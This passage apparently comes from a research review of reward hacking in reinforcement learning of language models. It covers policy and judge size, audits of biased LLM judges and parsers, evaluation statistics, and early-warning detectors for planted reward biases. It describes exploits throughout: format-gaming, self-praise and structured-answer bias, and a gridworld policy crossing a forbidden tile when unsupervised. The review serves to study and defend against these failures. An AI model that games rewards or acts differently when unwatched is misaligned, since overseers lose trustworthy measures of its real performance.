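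A high $R^2$ may mean that a small model has learned little besides length, rather than that it has a stronger preference for length. Suppose length contributes a variance of 1 to the implicit reward of two models, and everything else contributes 1 in the small model and 4 in the large one. $R^2$ is then 0.5 for the small model and 0.2 for the large one, although both favour long answers equally. Adding a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training did not stop the overoptimisation, so length isn't the only cause.

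This design uses the same network as policy and scorer, so it can't separate the effects of a weak policy from those of a weak scorer. Gao and colleagues used a separate proxy and found that a larger policy gained less from training but did not overoptimise more.

### The same reward at several sizes

Newer studies keep the scorer fixed and change only the policy's size. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on questions about images. The policy had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. Another also depended on keyword matches with a reference answer.

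A judge model with 235 billion parameters classified 42.6% of answers from the smallest policy trained on the cruder reward as reward hacking. The rate fell to 33.2% at 4 billion parameters, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion, so nearly all the improvement came by 8 billion. Even at 32 billion, the judge rated 54.9% of answers worse than those from the same model before reinforcement learning. With the better reward, the 4-billion-parameter policy had a rate of 16.6%, lower than the 32-billion-parameter policy's rate with the cruder reward.

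The hacking rate includes failures the model already made before reinforcement learning, so some of the larger models' advantage may come from a better start. Yao and colleagues also ran a stress test in which one exact refusal phrase earned +5 and every other answer −1. From 2 to 8 billion parameters, the rate stayed between 48% and 53% with GRPO and between 67% and 68% with RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. Size clearly helped only with DAPO, lowering the rate from 67.2% to 45.5%.

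*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models reviewed its verdicts. All three policies reached a similar training reward, and the larger ones did better with the panel. But the share of newly credited criteria (those for which a policy first earned credit during training) that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate at every size. This is good evidence that exploiting a weak judge is not limited to small policies, at least between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

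A larger policy can also start getting worse earlier in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies to write stories using online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt and a judge picks the better one. A fixed 32-billion-parameter model provided the gold score. When the judge was a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned before its verdict, the gold scores of the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies were still near their best when training ended at about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy's score peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy's around step 130, though the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak.

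The decline depended on the judge as well as the policy. With a judge of the same size that gave its verdict without reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 450. It peaked 302 Elo points higher than with the reasoning judge, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 85% of comparisons. The choice of judge made little difference for the smallest policy.

Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but these curves don't show the mechanism, in their view. Their gold model learned from Reddit votes, and its scores may also be misleading. When a different judge compared outputs from 4-billion-parameter policies, it preferred outputs from policies trained with the non-reasoning judge in only 42 of 80 cases.

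### Gridworlds with a hidden score

The gold scores in these studies come from other language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) avoids this by adapting the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games from 2017. The policy sees the grid as text and chooses a move. A program calculates both the proxy reward (the "observed reward") and the true score (the "hidden score").

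They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with the same settings throughout. Before training, all four scored near the minimum, with no gap of this kind between the observed and hidden scores. Two of the games they used for training have a reward that can be exploited:

- In Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward includes a penalty for this only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes it.
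- In Boat Race, the policy earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It should complete laps, but it can also step back and forth over a single arrow.

Policies of every size learned both exploits. In Absent Supervisor, the two smallest policies ended with a hidden score near zero. Two of the three runs at 7 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, while the 14-billion-parameter policy reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Çağatan and Zhao write that the gap between the two measures narrowed at 14 billion, but these rounded figures give a gap of 15 at both sizes. The larger policy was therefore better at reaching the goal but probably crossed the forbidden tile just as often.

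In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies both earned an observed reward of about 22 with a hidden score near zero. Completing laps would have given a hidden score of almost 50.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to a lack of exploration. They argue that a language model is competent enough to find a rewarding strategy immediately, so it never tries the safe one. Prompting the model to explore only delayed the exploit, and neither finer credit for individual steps nor a longer record of past moves prevented it.

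The observed reward alone may explain this. An untrained 235-billion-parameter model that completed laps in Boat Race earned an observed reward of 24, hardly more than the 22 from stepping back and forth. In Absent Supervisor, the safe path earns less than the exploit whenever the supervisor is absent. More capacity can't be expected to help when honest behaviour earns little or no more reward than the exploit, and more exploration wouldn't change which behaviour the reward favours.

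By contrast, the observed and hidden scores are the same in a game called Island Navigation. The 7-billion-parameter policy and the smaller ones walked into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. This ended the game early and avoided the penalties for further steps. One of the three runs at 14 billion parameters found the real goal and scored close to the maximum. Size may therefore help when the intended strategy scores higher, though one success in three runs is weak evidence.

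Çağatan and Zhao used instruction-tuned models because small models without that training often gave invalid actions. Their results therefore concern valid moves that defeat the purpose of the game, and provide little evidence about whether small policies produce more invalid outputs.

### Three small models under composite rewards

In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) used composite rewards, which depend partly on layout. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model based on Qwen, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron and an older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model, with two random seeds each. On GSM8K math problems, a correct answer earned 2.0 points. Tags, format, a numeric answer and non-empty sections earned up to 1.7 more.

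Reward and accuracy both rose at every size for about 500 steps and then levelled off. At the end, the 7-billion-parameter model had the highest reward, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the highest accuracy. The layout parts of the reward can produce this difference in ranking, because an output with all the required tags and sections earns 1.2 points more than one with none, which equals the reward from an extra 60 percentage points of accuracy.

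The small model probably lost many of those points because its outputs, which averaged 450 to 500 tokens, were often cut off at the 512-token limit. The reversal therefore shows that the reward is a poor way to compare models, but it isn't evidence of reward hacking, since accuracy didn't fall in any of the three models as the reward rose.

The models ranked differently when trained on ARC, a dataset of science questions. The 4-billion-parameter model had the highest reward and accuracy, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest. Accuracy changed only modestly while reward rose more, so much of the reward gain may have come from layout.

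The next table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt before and after GRPO with groups of four. None of the training problems came from these benchmarks.

| Model | GSM-Plus (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | Codeforces (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen, 1.5B | 33.5 → 34.8 | 70.8 → 73.2 | 7.9 → 9.1 | 4.3 → 5.1 |
| Nemotron, 4B | 9.1 → 19.5 | 11.6 → 12.6 | 14.2 → 12.4 | 3.3 → 2.3 |
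| DeepSeek chat, 7B | 25.6 → 40.3 | 15.0 → 15.5 | 20.6 → 21.8 | 0.8 → 1.7 |

There is no consistent trend with model size. The smallest model was already far ahead on MATH-500 before this training because its developers had trained it for reasoning. The only losses in the table are at 4 billion parameters.

For programming, correctness earned only 1.0 of a possible 3.1 points. During this training, the 7-billion-parameter model's performance dropped as its KL divergence rose. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to superficial patterns that score well, yet its Codeforces result improved. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on another programming benchmark, APPS, fell from 8.8% to 6.3%. Training fewer of its layers brought the score to 10.1%, and doubling the correctness weight as well brought it to 10.4%, so the reward weights seem to have been a minor cause.

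After the same training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely produced well-formed reasoning tags or put its answer in the required answer tags. These invalid outputs lost reward, so the model was failing to follow the format rather than exploiting it.

### The size of the scorer

Teams with a small policy often use a small reward model too, and the reward model's size can matter as much as the policy's. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its score largely by writing longer answers. With the largest, answer length was much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher.

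In the story-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues got similar results with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that gave verdicts without reasoning. The policy's peak gold score was 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Among judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Zhao and colleagues' tests with empty replies also showed that a larger scorer isn't always safer.

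### Differences in family and training length

Model family can matter more than size. In Countdown-Code, the demonstrations that led Qwen3-8B to hack had almost no such effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Khalifa and colleagues conclude from their tests on ordinary programming problems that larger models and those specialised for code are more vulnerable. However, the three models in that test had 7, 7 and 8 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show an effect of size. The largest, Qwen3-8B, had the lowest hacking rate after reinforcement learning, at 17%, less than half that of either other model.

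Training length can also change how the model sizes rank. In the story-writing runs with the reasoning judge, the largest policy was at its best at step 130 and long past its peak by step 460. Equal numbers of steps also don't mean equal amounts of optimisation, since Rafailov and colleagues' smallest model moved furthest from its starting point under the same settings.

The comparisons within one model family suggest that size helps mainly by making honest answers more successful. This protects a policy when honest answers score higher than the exploit, but not in a game like Boat Race, where they score about the same. The evidence that small models find cruder exploits is weaker. It comes mostly from the results on length and from the doubled translations, which appeared at half a billion parameters but not at 8 billion, though the models came from different families. A developer who tests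 a reward on a small policy before training a larger one may therefore see failures that the larger policy would avoid and miss others that it would develop.

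## Audits of held-out evaluation

A trial run on a small policy can reveal a flawed reward only if the evaluation can detect the failure. Testing on new prompts isn't enough if the evaluation uses the same scorer as training.

### One run in sixteen

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case of reward hacking found by accident. Su was comparing rewards for models that should decline to answer unanswerable questions, and trained four models of 4 to 9 billion parameters with GRPO on four mixtures of data. For HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o also graded the evaluation, which included 150 factual questions from SimpleQA, a dataset Su did not use for training.

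Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal, but the run that trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone did not. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o marked about 5% of the model's SimpleQA answers correct, and a few hundred steps later it marked about 95% correct. On HotpotQA the rate rose from about 30% to 95%. Su had the other fifteen runs for comparison and distrusted the sudden jump. A team with only this run might have reported a breakthrough on an unseen benchmark.

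Su then used a program to check whether each response contained the reference answer or its significant words. The table gives results on the 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training.

| Policy | Contains the reference answer (%) | Judged correct (%) | Accepted responses without the reference answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 8.0 | 5.3 | 12 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 6.7 | 31.3 | 85 |
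| Qwen3-4B, mixed data | 10.0 | 4.7 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0 | 4.0 | 33 |

GPT-4o accepted 47 of the suspect policy's responses, and 40 of those lacked the reference answer. The 7 that contained it make up 15% of the accepted responses. Su's opening summary gives this share as 6.7%, but in the table 6.7% is the share of all responses.

The 31.3% is also far below the 95% on the training curve, and Su doesn't explain the difference. This makes the size of the effect uncertain, but either figure is a large rise from 5.3%. The number of responses containing the reference answer went from 12 to 10, so the true score did not improve while the proxy rose about sixfold. The program's check is crude, since it can miss a correct paraphrase or credit a response that mentions the right answer and then gives another. The suspect policy wrote longer responses, which have more chances to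 include the right words, so this second error probably raised its count.

The percentages in the last column are hard to compare across policies because some come from very few responses; the 33% for Qwen3-8B is two out of six. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses a better measure in its own experiments with judge models. The measure is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted by the judge, minus the same share at step 0, so that the judge's original errors don't count as hacking. In Su's figures, with the reference check as the true score, the share rose 26 points, from 0.7% for the untrained Qwen3-4B to 26.7% after training on HotpotQA.

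### Regrading and reformatting the answers

To rule out luck in the grading, Su had GPT-4o grade the suspect policy's responses five more times. It accepted between 32.0% and 34.0% of them on SimpleQA and between 48.7% and 51.3% on HotpotQA, and 95% to 97% of responses got the same grade every time. Regrading measures only random error, because a judge with a consistent bias will repeat it. The close agreement could have falsely reassured someone who hadn't checked the reference answers.

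On HotpotQA, 59% of the responses contained headings and 55% had a "Key context" section with invented background, compared with at most 22% and 13% in any other run. Headings and invented context break no stated rule, so a validity check would have passed these outputs even though they were wrong.

Su then tested whether layout alone could change the judge's grades. GPT-4o rewrote the responses of several policies with headings and bullet points, without changing the underlying answers, and graded them again. Su repeated the test with a second rewriter, labelled "GPT-5 (o3)". The table shows the percentage judged correct.

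| Policy and test | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| HotpotQA only, SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Untrained, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| HotpotQA only, HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

The untrained model's scores rose by 7 to 15 points in all four tests. Su concludes that GPT-4o is biased towards structured answers and that the suspect policy had already exploited this bias, so changing the layout further did not raise its scores. Three of the policy's four results fit this explanation, but its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points when GPT-4o did the rewriting, almost as much as the untrained model's.

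Layout is probably only part of the explanation. After rewriting, GPT-4o still accepted no more than 20.0% of the untrained model's SimpleQA answers, well below 31.3%, so length, invented context or confident wording may also have helped the suspect policy. The rewriting could also have changed the answers themselves. A strong model that knows the correct answer might fix a wrong one, and then some of the gain would reflect a real improvement in accuracy. Running the reference check on the rewritten responses would test for this.

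Su later replaced the long grading prompt, which had worked examples and rules for special cases, with a five-line instruction to check whether the two answers mean the same thing. The new judge runs at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from its verdicts. Su has trained many more models with it and has seen no more hacking.

This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only one run in sixteen failed under the old judge. If the risk were still one in sixteen, sixteen more runs would all look normal 36% of the time, and it would take 47 runs for the chance of seeing no failures to fall below 5%. Su doesn't say how many runs used the new judge. The new judge also scores outputs in both training and evaluation, so a subtler exploit than the first could again be mistaken for progress.

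### Two scorers on the same answers

Su's reference check worked because each question had a short answer. For open-ended questions, a developer can have a second judge grade the same responses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used this method to evaluate a 7-billion-parameter policy on 300 held-out medical prompts and 300 held-out science prompts. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a panel of stronger models graded the responses by the same criteria, so any gap between their scores came from the judges.

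The scores GPT-4o-mini gave on these new prompts rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. The whole panel rejected a growing share of the newly credited criteria, from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger training judge, the two sets of scores stayed close together.

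Even the panel wasn't fully independent, because it used the same lists of criteria as the training judge. Judges with the lists preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model, but strong judges without the lists preferred the untrained model. The trained policy's gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. An evaluation can therefore miss the same flaws as the training judge if it shares either the judge's criteria or its underlying model. Related training data can have the same effect, as in He and colleagues' translation runs, where COMET rose while BLEURT fell.

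Hidden tests for computer programs can also fail honest attempts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested commercial coding agents, which are far larger than the models discussed here, on 154 hard programming problems and withheld up to ten tests per problem. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. On review, seven were reward hacks, three were shortcuts that work only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed a special case.

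Three other shortcuts passed every visible and hidden test. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they left the same kinds of input untested. A judge model that read the code was more reliable on clearly specified problems, where GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. But the dataset had only 12 confirmed cases of hacking, and Gabor and colleagues didn't review every solution that their detectors passed.

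### Three parsers and one set of outputs

Parsers, like judges, can make an evaluation misleading. In a 2026 audit of GRPO, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems with several rewards and measured each run in more than one way. The prompt asked the model to work step by step and put its final answer inside answer tags. The researcher tested the model on 50 held-out problems every 20 training steps. The reported rates are all consistent with eight sampled answers per problem, or 400 per test.

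The table shows results before and after training, with accuracy based on the last number in each output.

| Reward | Share of outputs with answer tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct number anywhere in the output | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both, weighted 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

The starting values differ because the first run used different hardware, and the difference gives a rough idea of the noise in these measurements.

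By the end of training under the format-only reward, every output followed the format, but almost none was correct. The auditor suggests that once all the answers in a group earn full reward, their advantages are zero and nothing keeps accuracy from falling. This could explain why accuracy didn't recover, but not why it fell, because it was already down to 0.060 by step 20, and until then the policy was still learning to use the tags. The policy may have copied the sample answer in the prompt, the number 42 in tags, which would have earned full reward. Counting the outputs that gave 42 would test this.

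The auditor then compared three parsers on 500 outputs, which probably came from the untrained model. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the outputs and identified the answer in each one. Precision is the share of a parser's "correct" marks that were right, and recall is the share of correct outputs that the parser marked correct. The last column was calculated from the audit's counts.

| Parser accepts an output if the correct number is | Precision | Recall | Accuracy it would report (%) |
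|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the output | 0.703 | 0.964 | 38.4 |
| The last number in the output | 0.962 | 0.914 | 26.6 |
| Inside the answer tags | 0.957 | 0.314 | 9.2 |

The judge marked 28.0% of the outputs correct. The loosest parser accepts numbers that appear only in the working, while the strictest rejects correct answers without tags. The last-number parser makes few mistakes of either kind, but it fails on sentences such as "Mike pays $3 every 7 days", where the answer is not the last number.

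Before relying on the judge, the auditor labelled 50 outputs by hand. The judge agreed with 48 of the labels (96%), and the auditor traced both disagreements to errors in the hand labels. With so few outputs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%.

These differences can reverse the conclusion about whether a training run helped. In a run that rewarded the correct number anywhere in the output, the reward score rose from 0.377 to 0.498 and last-number accuracy rose by 8 points. But only 6.2% of the final outputs had answer tags, so accuracy under a parser that reads only the tags couldn't have exceeded 6.2%, down from about 10% at the start. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the same reward had a similar gain in score, but its use of tags rose from 0.230 to 0.398, so the strict parser would have been less misleading.

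### Greedy and sampled answers

How a policy generates its answers also matters. Sampled decoding, which GRPO uses during training, draws each token at random according to the policy's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The auditor trained one policy with each parser as the accuracy reward and tested every policy with both decoding methods on 50 problems. The judge scored the greedy answers, and the last-number parser scored the sampled ones.

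| Parser used as the reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.460 | 0.265 |
| Anywhere in the output | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Inside the answer tags | 0.480 | 0.282 |

Training on the last number seems to have lowered accuracy by 14 points with greedy decoding and raised it by 6 with sampled decoding. The policy trained on tagged answers was the best of the three with greedy decoding and the worst with sampled decoding. The scorer also changed with the decoding method, but this explains little of the gap, since the last-number parser scored the untrained model's greedy answers at about 0.440, close to the judge's 0.460.

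Sampled and greedy accuracy can move in opposite directions without any mistake in the evaluation. Suppose greedy decoding solves a problem exactly when the policy's chance of solving it by sampling is above one half. Training lowers that chance from 0.55 to 0.45 on 5 of 50 problems and raises it from 0.1 to 0.3 on 20 others. Sampled accuracy rises by 7 points and greedy accuracy falls by 10. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the sampling temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the quantity being measured. In one of his examples, the same model has an average accuracy of 2/3 at the normal temperature and 3/4 at temperature zero.

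An evaluation should use the decoding method that the finished model will use. Comparing a greedy score from before training with a sampled score from after training would be worse than using either method for both scores.

### What fifty prompts can establish

The audit's most surprising claim is that the most accurate parser made the worst reward. It rests mainly on the greedy scores of 0.46 for the untrained model and 0.32 for the policy trained on the last number, which are 23 and 16 correct answers out of 50. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

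$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46\times0.54}{50}+\frac{0.32\times0.68}{50}}\approx 0.097$$

The gap of 0.14 is 1.45 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.33, so the data are compatible with no difference. Even this interval may be slightly too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small evaluations and found that the usual intervals contain the true value less often than they should. For a single model's accuracy on 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which are easy to compute. With their uniform prior and unpaired data, the probability that the untrained model is really better is about 92%.

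A paired test would use more of the information, since both policies answered the same 50 problems. Some problems are easy for both and some are hard for both, and comparing the policies problem by problem removes this shared variation. With $\rho$ for the correlation between the two policies' results, Miller's formula is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

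A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error from 0.097 to 0.068, and the gap would then be about two standard errors.

The exact result depends on how many problems only the trained policy solved and how many only the untrained model solved. The second number must be seven higher than the first.

| Solved only by the untrained model | Solved only by the trained policy | Two-sided p-value |
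|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.092 |
| 14 | 7 | 0.19 |

The difference is significant at the 5% level only if the trained policy solved at most one problem that the untrained model missed. The auditor compared the two sets of answers by hand and attributed most of the losses to small arithmetic errors, but published only the totals.

*Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) reports the full counts for a difference of about the same size. Of 198 problems, a model solved 79 both with and without a draft, 39 only with it, 13 only without it, and 67 in neither case. Its solve rate was 13 percentage points higher with the draft. That difference is 2.6 standard errors if the two conditions are treated as independent samples, and 3.7 if the calculation accounts for their using the same problems.

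Testing on more problems would help as much as pairing. If 26% of problems separate the two policies, as in the third row of the table of p-values, a paired test needs about 96 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point difference. A test on the full GSM8K test set, with about 1,300 problems, could detect a difference of 4 points. Sampling more answers to the same 50 problems is less useful because it reduces what *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise, but not the noise from the choice of problems. Answers to the same problem also aren't independent, so the 400 sampled answers in each of the auditor's tests can't count as 400 separate observations.

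Sampling error is unlikely to explain the fall from 0.228 to 0.025 under the format-only reward, which would be about 3.2 standard errors even if the eight answers to each problem were always all right or all wrong. Under the same assumption, the rise from 0.258 to 0.335 under the second reward would be only 0.8 standard errors.

Each reward had only one training run, and no test on these answers can make up for that. A paired test could show that one trained policy is worse than the untrained model, but a second run with a different random seed might still do better. As the auditor argues, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the most accurate parser always makes the best reward, but only if the difference is real and not noise.

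### A scoring order

The parser results suggest an order for reporting an evaluation. Let $N$ be the number of outputs, $V$ the number of valid ones and $C$ the number that are both valid and correct. The developer reports the validity rate $V/N$, then the accuracy over all outputs $C/N$, then the accuracy among valid outputs $C/V$. They are related by

$$\frac{C}{N}=\frac{V}{N}\times\frac{C}{V}$$

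*CausalEvo* (2026), a study of health-care agents, reports the same three quantities and counts invalid outputs as errors in its main accuracy figure. When the true score isn't binary, the average score over all outputs can replace $C/N$, with invalid outputs scored as zero, provided that zero is the lowest possible score.

The validity rate comes first because it is needed to interpret the other two. In the audit's run with tagged answers as the reward, tagged accuracy over all outputs rose from 0.100 to 0.270, but not all of that gain reflects better mathematical ability. The share of outputs with tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890, while accuracy among tagged outputs rose only from 24% to 30%. If it had stayed at 24%, better formatting alone would have raised the overall figure to 0.213, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

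Accuracy over all outputs should be the main result, because accuracy among valid outputs can rise while the policy gets worse. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard problems. Before training, the model gives 100 valid answers to the easy problems, 70 of them correct, and 80 valid answers to the hard problems, 20 of them correct. Training leaves its answers to the easy problems unchanged and makes all its answers to the hard problems invalid. Accuracy among valid outputs rises from 50% to 70%, while accuracy over all outputs falls from 45% to 35%.

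| | Validity rate | Accuracy over all outputs | Accuracy among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 180/200 = 90% | 90/200 = 45% | 90/180 = 50% |
| After training | 100/200 = 50% | 70/200 = 35% | 70/100 = 70% |

Accuracy among valid outputs rises by 20 points, although the policy hasn't improved on any problem. A developer who dropped the invalid outputs before scoring would report the increase as progress.

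Some researchers exclude outputs that their parser can't read. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) does so on the ground that these outputs reflect faults in the models, not in the parser. That seems a better reason to count them as failures than to exclude them. The choice made little difference there, since the parser failed on only 1.3% of the responses in a manual check, but it could decide the result for a hacked policy.

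Some invalid outputs, however, are caused by the evaluation. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026), repairing the code that generated and routed one model's outputs raised the share of parseable outputs from 0.208 to 0.993 and the average score over all outputs from 0.168 to 0.788. Dividing each average score by the matching share gives about 0.81 before the repair and 0.79 after it, so the model's parseable answers did not improve. Developers should therefore record why each output failed, separating cut-off answers and server errors from rule violations. *CausalEvo* retries a request only if it returned no output, so that a badly formatted answer is never retried.

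Counting invalid outputs as failures also mixes skill at the task with skill at following instructions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which tests language models on sorting documents into 16 categories, acknowledges this. Mistral 7B gave unreadable replies for 2,771 of 38,377 documents, while another model did so for only 9. The study therefore repeated its comparisons between prompts using only documents with readable replies to every prompt. Mistral's accuracy rose by about three points, but every comparison still favored the same prompt as before.

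A developer can use the same check to compare the model before and after training, by measuring accuracy on the problems that both versions answered validly. In the invented example, these are the 100 easy problems, and both versions score 70% on them. The entire drop in accuracy therefore came from outputs that had become invalid.

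## Tests of early-warning checks

An evaluation after training can show that a policy has got worse, but by then the developer has paid for the whole run and may have kept no earlier checkpoint worth using. A check during training can prevent this. Its value depends on how early it fires, how often it fires on healthy runs, and whether it catches exploits its designers didn't anticipate. The last of these matters most for a new reward, because a developer who already knows the exploit can block it with a gate.

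### Hacking with a known starting point

Nobody can say how early a check fires without knowing when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by planting the flaw themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, uses the judge model Qwen3.5-27B in two roles. In one, it grades each output from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. In the other, it looks only for one chosen feature, and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the sum

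$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

The clean score stands in for the true score. Two of the researchers graded outputs from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, a dataset of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, a set of health questions. Biases planted in the proxy reward favoured particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the model's own answer, or a rigid three-part layout. Six of the eight combinations of dataset and bias ended in reward hacking, with the proxy reward rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. The policy didn't learn to exploit closings on VerInstruct or the layout on HealthBench, perhaps because it produced them too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them. All four features can appear in an output that obeys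 every stated rule, so a validity check could easily miss these hacks.

Wang and colleagues dated the onset of hacking with two signals:

- The gap is the average difference between the proxy reward and the clean score.
- The shortcut share is the percentage of high-scoring outputs (those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99) that contain the planted feature, according to a pattern-matching program.

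They smoothed both signals over five steps and tried 12 pairs of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for the share. Each pair gives a candidate onset, the first step at which both signals reach their thresholds. The table shows the most common candidate and the range across all 12 pairs.

| Dataset and shortcut | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, closing phrase | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
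| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Both signals measure how often outputs use the shortcut. Each output that earns the bonus adds 0.5 to the gap, so an average gap of 0.08 means that 16% of outputs earned it. The onset therefore marks when the shortcut became common, which may not be when quality began to fall.

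Some of these hacks left little time to react. On HealthBench, the share of outputs with the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. A developer who tested the model every 50 steps could have missed the entire rise. The layout on VerInstruct spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs. The layout was also the hardest feature for Qwen3-4B to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the model for each feature directly, it succeeded 66% of the time with the layout and at least 95% of the time with the others.

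### Predicting which shortcut comes first

The odds ratio in the table measures how often the shortcut accompanied success in the first 60 steps. With $B$ for an output that contains the shortcut and $T$ for one with a clean score above 0.5,

$$\text{OR}=\frac{P(B\mid T)\,/\,(1-P(B\mid T))}{P(B\mid \text{not }T)\,/\,(1-P(B\mid \text{not }T))}$$

For example, if a phrase appears in 20% of successful outputs and 10% of the others, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25. Wang and colleagues found that shortcuts with lower ratios took longer to emerge. Their explanation is that training on the real task reinforces features common in good answers and discourages those common in bad ones.

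The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but with six runs its two-sided p-value is about 0.06. Wang and colleagues claim that the relationship holds for other bonus sizes, but their own figures contradict this. With a bonus of 0.3, the VerInstruct layout had a higher ratio than the HealthBench words (0.88 against 0.79) but emerged much later, at step 316 instead of 133. The order was also wrong with a bonus of 1. The ratio may still help a developer rank shortcuts that already look suspicious, but it can't reveal one that nobody has thought of.

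Hacking began earlier when the bonus was larger. For the HealthBench words, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with a bonus of 0.5, and step 70 with a bonus of 1.

### Damage that a general benchmark missed

Wang and colleagues tested each trained model on a benchmark close to its training task and on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a judge model compares pairs of answers. IFBench measures how well a model follows precise instructions.

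| Reward | Trained on VerInstruct: IFBench | Trained on VerInstruct: Arena-Hard | Trained on HealthBench: HealthBench | Trained on HealthBench: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Bonus for words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
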